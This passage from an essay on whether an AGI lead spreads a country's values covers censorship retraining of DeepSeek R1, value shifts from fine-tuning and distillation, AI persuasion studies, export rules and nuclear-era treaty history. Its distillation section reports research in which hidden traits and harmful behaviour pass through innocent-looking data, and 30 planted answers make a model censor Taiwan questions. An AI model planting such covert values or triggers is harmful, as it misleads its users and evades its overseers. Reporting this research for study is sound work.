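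So one company removed most of the visible censorship from a leading Chinese model within weeks, though imperfectly. It would also have had to repeat the work for each new model. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's next release of R1 gave ready-made Party positions where the first had left things out. By May 2026, according to ChinAI, Perplexity had stopped offering its retrained R1 and was offering Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model.

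Many companies don't retrain the model to change its values. Nvidia offered R1 to businesses on its own software for 4,500 dollars a year per chip, and the China Media Project found no sign that it had retrained the model, which still called Taiwan's "reunification" unstoppable. Nvidia held that developers who used the model were responsible for adapting it. A copy on Amazon's cloud is a puzzling exception. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its answers on China did not stand out from those of mostly Western models, while the standard R1's did. The values in an open-weight model may therefore survive mainly because removing them costs money and few customers ask for it.

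### How easily further training changes a model

Experiments on smaller models show why retraining can work well in one case and badly in another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. They trained eleven copies of Llama 3.1 on different mixtures of answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. Among the copies' answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0 to 99 percent.

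Next they tried to bring the copies back to an even split. Training again on example answers worked for all eleven, as long as between 40 and 60 percent of the new examples were Democratic. Training on a balanced set of pairs of better and worse answers left the copies close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan copy needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to get there. A third method rewards the model for some of its own answers. With some copies, no mixture restored the balance, likely because a model that nearly always gives the Republican answer rarely produces a Democratic one to reward.

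In the experiments in *Value Drifts* (2025), training on example answers set most of a model's values, and later training on preferences changed them little. A company that wants to replace a model's politics should therefore write new example answers, which is roughly what Perplexity did.

The old values can come back, though. When Liu, Xu and colleagues weakened the effect of the last round of training, copies that had gone from Republican to Democratic answers returned to Republican ones on 59 percent of the questions where they had sided with Democrats. Copies that had been Republican throughout never switched. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes a similar tendency for models to return towards what they learned before post-training. R1 1776's relapse under compression looks similar, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

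A customer can also change a model's politics without meaning to. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, defensible answers that mentioned no parties or politicians. One set of answers leaned right and another leaned left. They then asked about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had an AI rate the model's responses on a political scale from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning set moved the responses 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved them 0.17 to the left. Even training on 62 ordinary business and finance questions produced about three quarters of the effect.

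The size of these shifts depends on the model and the measure. They were much smaller in Google's open-weight Gemma 3, and GPT-4.1 also changed only slightly on a test based on opinion surveys, which needed no AI judge. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training moved models' scores on a popular political quiz whatever the training text was about. A changed score is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed a text's politics. Graham and colleagues have stronger evidence, because training on opposite answers to the same questions pushed the model in opposite directions.

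### Closed and open-weight models

OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues trained it through OpenAI's service, and their data passed the company's screening. So the values in a closed model aren't fixed either if its maker lets customers train it.

But the altered copy stays on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI decides whether to offer such training, what data to reject and which filters to put around the model, and it can withdraw the model from everyone at once. The maker of an open-weight model gives up this control on release. It can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and it may never learn how those copies have been altered.

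A maker can keep both kinds of control over the same model by offering it both as a download and on its own website. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran a downloaded copy, but the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter.

This makes the White House's hope for open models "founded on American values" harder to fulfil. Publishing a model helps it spread, but leaves its developer little control over what stays in it. A government that dislikes the model's values could pay to retrain it and give its citizens the altered version. It would have more trouble altering a closed American model, but could block it. Chinese companies face the same problem with the open-weight models they publish. An open model is most likely to keep the values that the people running it share or haven't noticed.

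### What a student model takes from its teacher

A model's values can also spread through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. If those answers contain political opinions, the student will learn some of them. It is harder to say whether the values carry over when the student sees only neutral material.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The same procedure passed on harmful behaviour through data that looked innocent. It worked only when teacher and student started from the same base model, such as GPT-4.1. The researchers don't know the mechanism, and Nature Asia's summary of the version published in Nature in 2026 notes that they tested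 only simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open-weight models they trained with LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. In one experiment, the student model named wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 50 percent of its answers with the instructions used in training and 13 percent without them. Nief and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI trains models for its customers, so they leave the original results with GPT-4.1 unexplained.

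Hidden transfer may not need a shared base model when the training material is less artificial than random numbers. If so, a Chinese developer that trains a model on answers from Claude or ChatGPT could pick up their leanings. Liu, Xu and colleagues took Llama models with opposing political slants and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. In every combination, the student leaned further towards its teacher's side than a student of the opposing teacher did. The Qwen student picked up the least. The effect may have crossed between model families because answers to knowledge questions can convey more than random numbers do.

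How much of R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it depends heavily on the choice of training examples. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, on about 800,000 samples. When Naseh and colleagues gave them the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, they censored at most 0.3 percent. The true figure may be higher, because Rager and colleagues searched for forbidden topics from scratch and found that the largest Llama-based model still refused many sensitive subjects. Naseh and colleagues also ran their own distillation, training a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples. Adding 30 censored answers about Taiwan made the model censor 95.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its mathematics and science scores. Qwen is a Chinese model, which may have made this easier.

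The same thing can happen by accident. Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which a Californian company trained on R1's output, told the China Media Project that people should keep an open mind about Taiwan and then that Taiwan was "an integral part of Chinese territory".

### Whether Chinese models took on American leanings

Anthropic and others accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale, though ChinAI doubts that those laboratories depend on it. If they do train their models on American models' answers, their models might have acquired some American attitudes along with the skills.

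A few findings may fit the idea that Chinese models pick up values through distillation from American ones. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that R1's answers to 100 questions about sensitive subjects in American politics were hard to tell apart from those of a mostly Western group of models. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and Chen (2025) found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. However, Chinese and American developers train on much of the same English-language web text, which could produce these results without distillation. Neither study tested for this by training the same Chinese base model with and without American models' answers and comparing the results.

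The refusal rates that Pan and Xu measured show that American attitudes have not displaced the ones Chinese law requires. Any influence from distillation is more likely to have survived on subjects the Chinese government doesn't regulate closely, such as manners, work, family life or American elections.

If distillation does transfer values, a Chinese company that copies Claude reduces the American lead but also spreads some American attitudes. Stopping the copying would protect the lead but slow that spread, so people who favor racing because a lead spreads American values would have to decide which matters more to them.

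### Whether chatbots change political opinions

A model could keep its maker's values perfectly without changing its users' opinions. The largest study of AI persuasion so far is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments with 76,977 people, the researchers used 19 language models to argue about 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

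Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the person and using a larger model had smaller effects. The successful methods worked by getting the models to produce more information, but they also made that information less accurate.

These percentages measure how much more persuasive one chatbot was than another, not how many participants changed their minds. If a conversation with an ordinary model moved people's opinions 4 points on a 100-point scale, a model that was 51 percent more persuasive would move them about 6 points. The percentages also don't show whether people still held the new opinion a month later, which matters most for lasting influence.

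*LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, summarises earlier experiments suggesting that AI-written messages shift attitudes on policy about as much as arguments written by humans. A chatbot's main advantage in persuasion may therefore be that it is cheap and can talk to millions of people at once.

The most important of these results for the race is that size mattered less than training and instructions. A government that wanted a persuasive chatbot would not need the world's best model, because it could train a year-old open-weight model to argue. However, Hackenburg and colleagues drew this conclusion about the models of 2025 and the near future, and today's are much more capable. A technical lead might matter more if a model understood people far better than any human campaigner.

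The experiments are also a poor guide to years of everyday use. The researchers had their chatbots try to persuade people on a political issue. Most people ask a chatbot for help with homework, work or a letter to the council, and any slant reaches them through omissions and assumptions in the answers. Each instance is probably weaker than a deliberate argument, but there may be thousands of them, and people may be less on their guard when nobody seems to be arguing.

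On the other hand, users also talk to friends, read the news and try rival chatbots, and someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics can switch to another. To find out which tendency is stronger, researchers would have to assign people at random to differently slanted assistants for a year or more and track their opinions throughout. Even that study would not show what happens when a whole country uses the same assistant, because then friends and newspapers would be repeating its answers too.

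## Whether the leading supplier sets standards and market rules

A country can influence how others use AI without changing anyone's political opinions. If it supplies most of the world's AI, it may end up deciding how products connect, which safety tests count and who may buy what. The White House assumes something like this when it predicts that the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

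Customers' dependence on the leading supplier could give it influence over standards and market rules. A tax office that builds its software around one company's models and data centres has to rewrite and retest that software before it can switch suppliers. The company can then oppose a new law by threatening to withdraw, and its home government can threaten to force it to. The threat is stronger at layers of the AI stack that take longer to replace. A customer may be able to switch chatbots in an afternoon but can need years to replace a data centre full of chips.

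A leading supplier can also shape the market through technical standards, which are shared specifications such as the format in which one program sends a request to another. Companies try to get standards written around products they already sell, so that their rivals have to adapt. Most standards are voluntary, but governments can write them into law. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) explains that World Trade Organization members that make a technical standard compulsory must base it on the relevant international one.

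A seller can also attach conditions to the sale, such as who may use the product and what records the buyer must keep. These terms work best when the buyer has no other supplier.

### The American export programme

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the whole American AI stack. The aim, as quoted by CyberScoop, was to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". From April to June 2026, groups of companies could propose packages covering hardware, data, models, security and applications.

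The department received 78 applications, three times its estimate, and officials worried about having too few staff to carry out the work, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the department chose the first 33 groups. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and that the chosen companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer.

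These are counts of sellers, so they don't show how many foreign ministries or hospitals have adopted American AI. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway, which would add little to American influence.

Chip sales are stronger evidence of demand. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American semiconductors. Qatar, a hereditary monarchy, can use these chips in its data centres without loosening its laws on political speech.

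The United States attaches conditions to its chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except for American companies that file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

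The conditions the United States places on chip exports give it real power over other countries' markets. A data centre in Malaysia has to investigate its Chinese customers because the United States requires it, whatever Malaysian law says. But this power comes from control over advanced chips, which the United States already has without having won a race to AGI. The conditions also restrict who gets computing power, not whether governments use it against their critics. Each new condition gives buyers another reason to look for a supplier that imposes fewer.

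### China's cheaper offer

Chinese companies compete largely on price and through open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, counted downloads from the site in the year to August 2025. Models from Chinese developers made up about 17 percent of downloads, and models from American developers about 16 percent. The count is more than a year old, and a download could be anything from a student's experiment to the start of a national health service's chatbot.

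Businesses may be more cautious about these models. Anthropic, which competes with them, wrote in May 2026 that companies use them less than the leading closed models. It added that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open publication and keeping their best models private. If that continues, Chinese models will lose much of what distinguishes them from their competitors.

China has less to offer in data centres. Alibaba and Huawei run cloud services abroad, including in Southeast Asia, but if Huawei makes only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, it will have few chips left to export after supplying Chinese customers. This matters for influence over rules, because countries depend more on a supplier of data centres than on a supplier of models they can download. Beijing can't switch off a model that a foreign ministry runs on its own computers, which is part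 of the appeal of such models to governments that worry about sanctions.

Many products also mix layers from both countries. Nvidia has sold R1 to businesses, for example, and Perplexity has used Kimi. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese stack "fanciful at best". If an Indonesian bank ran Qwen on Nvidia chips and built its own application on top, counting that as a win for either country would be misleading. American export rules would affect which chips the bank could get, Chinese training would influence what the model said about Taiwan, and Indonesian law would govern the customers' data.

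### American protocols, Chinese censorship

American engineers built the internet, and American officials long expected it to make other countries freer. The internet is therefore a good test of whether those who build a technology get to set its rules.

The builder did well on technical standards. In the mid-1970s, state telephone monopolies backed X.25, a rival to the American protocols known as TCP/IP, through the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the ITU backed another rival, OSI. Mueller and Yoo explain that X.25 treated computer networks too much like telephone networks, while OSI was complicated and slow to arrive. TCP/IP already worked and had users, and official approval wasn't enough for its rivals to overcome that.

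China used the standard American internet protocols but imposed its own political controls. In 1996 its State Council required all connections to foreign networks to pass through officially supervised gateways, which state-owned companies operate. In March 2000 President Clinton compared controlling the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. That September, China adopted rules requiring licences for internet providers and commercial websites, which let the authorities punish companies that allowed banned material to circulate. Later rules required providers to record which customer was using which address. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, wrote into national legislation the duties to check users' real identities and stop banned content.

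China also sought approval abroad for "cyber sovereignty", its principle that each state should control the internet within its borders. McKune and Ahmed (2018), in *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda*, trace the campaign through a 2009 agreement on information security with Russia and four Central Asian states, and a 2010 government white paper that claimed jurisdiction over the internet inside China. China held its first World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in 2014. At the second, in December 2015, Xi Jinping called on other countries to respect cyber sovereignty.

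China's appeal to sovereignty had some success at a 2012 ITU conference, where governments renegotiated a telecommunications treaty. Hulvey (2022), in *Cyber Sovereignty*, analysed the votes and debates and found that this appeal attracted more countries than the American one to free markets and individual freedom. China won over many developing countries and states with no strong ideological commitment to either side, although it had not built the technology. But the vote did not put the United Nations in charge of the internet, and a private organisation still manages domain names.

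The campaign was less organised than is sometimes claimed. Tai and Zhu (2022), in *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty*, point out that Beijing has never officially defined cybersovereignty or attached it to a full plan for reforming internet governance. They counted 44 mentions of the term in the printed People's Daily in 2016 and 13 in 2019. They think China has gained too much from the existing system to want to overturn it. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Indonesia have increased state control over online content, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Cyber Sovereignty is Too Much Cyber Sovereignty?*, but their governments had their own reasons.

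### Whether infrastructure carries values

In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei proposed that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) develop new internet protocols, which it called New IP. Western newspapers and campaigners feared that this would build authoritarian control into the internet everywhere. The proposal failed in December 2020 after many objections. Under the ITU's consensus rules a single government can usually block a technical standard, so China could not have won with just a majority.

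Mueller and Yoo argue that New IP would have done little to spread Chinese censorship even if it had passed. One feature would have attached an encrypted identifier to each piece of data a user sent. The identifier would help police only if internet providers had to keep accurate customer records and hand them over. Chinese law requires providers to do this, but installing Huawei's equipment would not give another country such laws. China also had little need for New IP because it could already identify users and cut them off.

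They think commercial aims explain the proposal at least as well. Huawei wanted networks reliable enough to control factory machinery, which matched the Chinese government's industrial plans. In their view, people who feared that Chinese infrastructure would spread authoritarianism made the same mistake as the Americans who had expected the internet to spread democracy. Both assumed that a technology would spread its maker's politics even to countries whose governments wanted something else.

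This argument is convincing for network protocols, but a protocol's design can still make control easier for a government that already wants it. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, can give every device its own address, which can make users easier to trace. China promoted it for nearly two decades, and Mueller and Yoo accept that traceability was part of the attraction.

American influence was also much stronger in the services that ran on top of the network. Facebook and Twitter decided what their users in dozens of countries could post, because they ran the services and could delete posts. Their power ended where a government blocked them, as China did. Other Western companies had the better technology but still removed apps or stored data locally at Beijing's request because they wanted access to the Chinese market, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as a condition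 of entry.

### The Brussels effect

The European Union has done this on a much larger scale. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls its influence abroad the "Brussels effect". A company that sells to Europeans must follow European rules, and making one product that meets the strictest rules is often cheaper than making several versions. European requirements then reach customers in countries that never adopted them. Foreign governments may also copy the laws, sometimes with the support of companies that already comply and want their local rivals to face the same costs.

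The best-known example of a law changing how companies behave abroad is the EU's data protection law, which is why so many websites around the world ask visitors about cookies. Europe had few large internet companies when the law took effect in 2018, so technical leadership can't explain its reach.

The evidence in AI is weaker. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, places duties on "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, and regulates general-purpose models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice for complying with the rules on general-purpose models. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so a safety test done for Europe also covers the model sold in Canada. However, these companies had already published safety policies, so the code may have changed their behaviour only slightly. South Korea's AI law, which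 took effect in January 2026, places similar duties on "high-impact" systems. South Korea may have copied the EU, or it may have arrived at the same fairly obvious idea independently.

AI companies can also avoid applying European rules elsewhere. In 2024 Meta kept its first Llama models that could interpret images out of the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation, and released them in other countries. Companies can easily change a chatbot's filters or labels for one region. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules about how developers train and test a model, which are hard to follow in only one place, and weakest for rules about what appears on a user's screen.

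The EU has also become less sure of its own AI law. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It also proposed dropping a requirement that companies train their staff in AI, and extending lighter paperwork rules to more businesses. The European Parliament and national governments both supported a delay in 2026.

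Supporters of delaying the AI Act pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply with it were late. But many European politicians also feared that strict rules would leave Europe even further behind the United States and China. Europe's large market gives it the power to regulate, but American companies' technical lead may have influenced the rules indirectly by making European governments more nervous about using that power.

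### Why AI may differ from cables

Someone who expects AI to spread its maker's values can reply that AI, unlike the internet, can influence what people write. A cable carries a petition and a propaganda poster equally well, but an AI model can refuse to write the petition or write a weak one. An AI agent that books travel, approves loans or files court papers also has to decide what to do when its instructions don't cover a situation, and its developer trained it to make those decisions. If agents come to do much of a government's paperwork, the way they handle these situations could have the effect of rules, even though no parliament passed them.

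The engineers who designed TCP/IP could not change how China used it, but the maker of a closed model keeps control of the model after the sale. In this respect the maker is more like Facebook, which set rules for people far outside the United States, than like a company that sells cables.

This is a good reply for closed models that run on the developer's computers, and it suggests that AI could give its maker more influence than the early internet gave American engineers. It is much weaker for open-weight models, which others can retrain, and for chips, which a country can use to train its own model. Governments can also require changes to a closed model before allowing it into their market, much as China did with apps. A small country has less bargaining power than China, but it can choose between several American and Chinese suppliers, and a supplier that demanded more than its rivals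 would lose business.

The same ability to interfere could put buyers off. A finance ministry might accept foreign cables because they do little but carry data. It has more reason to worry about a foreign AI system that reads its files and whose behaviour could change after an update. The more control the maker keeps, the more a government will want a local model or a second supplier, if it can find one that is good enough.

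### Which rules follow the leader

The leading supplier is more likely to set technical formats than other kinds of rules. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it. OpenAI's own format for sending requests to a model became so common that DeepSeek's service accepts it too. But a shared format also makes it easier for customers to switch suppliers. A customer who has written software for OpenAI can try DeepSeek after changing a few lines of code, so setting the standard gives OpenAI little power over that customer.

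A supplier has much more power when it controls scarce parts. The United States can decide which foreign data centres get the best chips and which customers those centres may serve, and few buyers have an equally good alternative. That power would shrink if Huawei caught up in chips, even if American companies still had the best models.

Rules on privacy, safety testing and consumer protection depend more on market size and a government's willingness to enforce them than on who the leading supplier is. Rules on censorship, surveillance and political organising depend mostly on domestic law. The case for racing is largely about this second group, where the leading supplier's influence looks weakest. For example, China censored the American-led internet, and Qatar can run American chips under its own laws.

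Closed AI services are the most likely exception, because their developers decide what their models will help people do. But several companies now offer capable models, so a government that dislikes one developer's terms can turn to another. Reaching AGI first would change this only if the leader's system were so much better that governments accepted the leader's terms rather than go without the system.

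## Whether a technical lead can be turned into treaties and institutions

A treaty can outlast the circumstances in which countries signed it. If the first country to build AGI could turn its lead into treaties before its rivals caught up, even a short lead might shape the rules for decades. Anthropic's hope that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules depends on similar reasoning.

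The argument that a technical lead can be turned into treaties and institutions is that it gives the leader more bargaining power. The leader can share its technology with countries that accept its rules and withhold it from those that don't, and a rival that has fallen behind may prefer an unfavorable treaty to none.

The opposite view is that rivals accept binding limits only when they are nearly equal. A country that signed a freeze while behind would be agreeing to stay behind, so if it expects to catch up in a few years, it does better to wait. The leader has little reason to restrain itself while it is ahead. Once both have the technology, each can offer to give something up and has reason to fear the other's capabilities.

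The bargaining power a country gets from a technical lead depends largely on what its rival expects if the talks fail. The lead gives it bargaining power if the rival thinks the lead will last, or expects to suffer badly before catching up. When nuclear deterrence rules out conquest, the rival has less to fear while it catches up.

The best historical test of whether a technical lead brings good treaties is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Good treaties should have been easier for the leader to get then than after a race to AGI, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the winner of a race to AGI would probably face a rival that could.

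### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on controlling atomic energy. That spring, advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, worked out a proposal. They reasoned that power stations and bombs need much the same materials and plants, so an inspector visiting a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its owner intended. They therefore wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and dangerous plants. Any such plant run by a country would then be a warning sign, whatever the country said it was for.

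Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a tougher version in June. The authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. Baruch added punishments for violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only in stages and after the controls were working.

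Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. This would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs and was the only country that knew from experience how to make them.

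Soviet officials also objected to losing their veto on the matter, and they expected America's friends to hold a majority on an authority that could decide where the Soviet Union built reactors. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had supplied American designs. Accepting the plan might have made permanent an inferiority that the Soviet Union could otherwise end within a few years by building its own bomb.

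At the end of 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The talks continued without result, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Historians still argue about whether Truman's government wanted Stalin to accept it.

### What the monopoly was worth

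James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in general, but it didn't. While only the United States had nuclear weapons, Stalin installed communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

One could reply that the United States barely used its lead. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and perhaps 170 three years later, but it never threatened to use them if the Soviet Union refused to sign an agreement on international control. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war to impose such control. That might have worked, but it would have relied on force, which the political case for racing is supposed to avoid.

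The lead was also shorter than American officials expected. Drexel notes that many of the bomb's developers believed it would give their country a lasting advantage. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, partly because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's good uranium. Soviet geologists found enough in central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. People who rely on export controls to preserve an AI lead might take this as a warning, although making advanced chips is much harder than mining uranium.

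The United States created lasting institutions in the 1940s. It shaped the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, mainly through its economic power. It helped found NATO in 1949, and the bomb contributed to that because western European governments wanted its protection. But these institutions were mostly for America's friends, and the Soviet Union stayed out of all three. A lead in AI might likewise help a country organise its allies, as Anthropic expects, without getting its main rival to accept an agreement.

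### Rules for an armed world

By the time Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs of some kind. He asked for much less than Baruch had. Governments would contribute nuclear material from their stocks to an international agency for peaceful use, without having to give up their weapons, mines or veto.

The Soviet government first insisted on a ban on using nuclear weapons, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned that power reactors also produce plutonium for bombs. It then joined the negotiations anyway, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. The agency's inspections were weak at first. India and other countries objected to inspections as intrusive, and the Soviet Union sided with those countries until about 1963, when it began to support inspections.

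By then the two superpowers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from others, including West Germany. They drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

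This history mostly supports the view that rivals need to be near parity before they will agree on rules, though "parity" overstates how close they must be. In 1968 the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but by then each could devastate the other, and that was enough for them to agree on rules for other countries. The first treaties limiting their own missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests is a partial exception. It limited both countries while the United States was well ahead, but both could still test underground.

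It is also only one case, and other things changed besides parity. Stalin died nine months before Eisenhower's speech, and a less suspicious Soviet leader might have bargained more seriously in 1946. Eisenhower also asked for less than the United States had in 1946, and that may have mattered as much as the Soviet bomb.

### What the first holder secured

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a privileged status to countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all have that status. China first tested a weapon in October 1964, 19 years after the United States. The treaty greatly favors countries that tested early, but it gives the United States no extra privileges for testing first.

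Drexel argues that the United States gained in other ways. Arms control treaties limited the number of weapons, which let it pursue better ones at lower cost. He also thinks clever nuclear diplomacy did more than nuclear superiority to win the Cold War. That claim is hard to test. His point about better weapons is more useful to people who favour racing, because it means a technical lead can still be an advantage under a treaty that treats both sides equally.

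The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted partly because most countries without the bomb are safer if their neighbours don't have it either, so they have their own reasons to keep the rules. It also helps that inspectors can weigh and count uranium and plutonium, and that many allies of the United States can rely on American weapons instead of building their own. In 1995, several years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Limits on the superpowers' own arsenals have not lasted as well. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

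An AI treaty modelled on nuclear treaties would need something for inspectors to count. Data centres and advanced chips might serve, but model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied by anyone who obtains them.

The bigger problem for the political case is that the nuclear rules do not cover how countries govern themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention elections or free speech, and the Soviet Union could not have signed it if it had required them. A treaty that both rivals accept will leave out most of what they disagree about, so it might give the leader a safer world but would spread very little of the leader's political system.

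### American and Chinese talks

The United States had the stronger models in 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first high-profile talks on AI. According to a magazine feature, *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), the Americans came prepared to discuss the gravest risks of advanced systems, but the Chinese turned the conversation to American export controls. The talks ended in deadlock. President Biden left office with only a nonbinding understanding that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

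China's choice of subject suggests that control of chips gives the United States more bargaining power than a lead in models. But the United States can't trade that control away without helping China catch up, and China may want American chips less than it did. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that China can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying they were "probably many years behind".

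Trump and Xi agreed on more when they met in Washington in September 2026. Besides the new dialogue on "super intelligence", the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* describes the Chinese account, which emphasises that the countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other.

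The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Both countries are in these talks because they are at or near the frontier. The American lead had no obvious effect on the terms, since each side promised the same things. The agreements resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which was useful to both and required neither to give up much. They only weakly support the view that rivals agree when each can hurt the other, because neither government has accepted a limit it would find painful. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), John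 Rapley says he thinks China won't slow down to calm American fears about American systems, and he describes Beijing's attitude as an invitation to the United States to slow down its own AI development.

The leading country may not want a treaty. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Two months earlier, Trump had gathered leading AI executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. A government that thinks it is winning has less reason to accept rules that would also bind it. The argument that a lead gives time to write treaties therefore depends on the leading country choosing to use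 the time that way.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has been more eager to found institutions, though its models trail the best American ones. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026).

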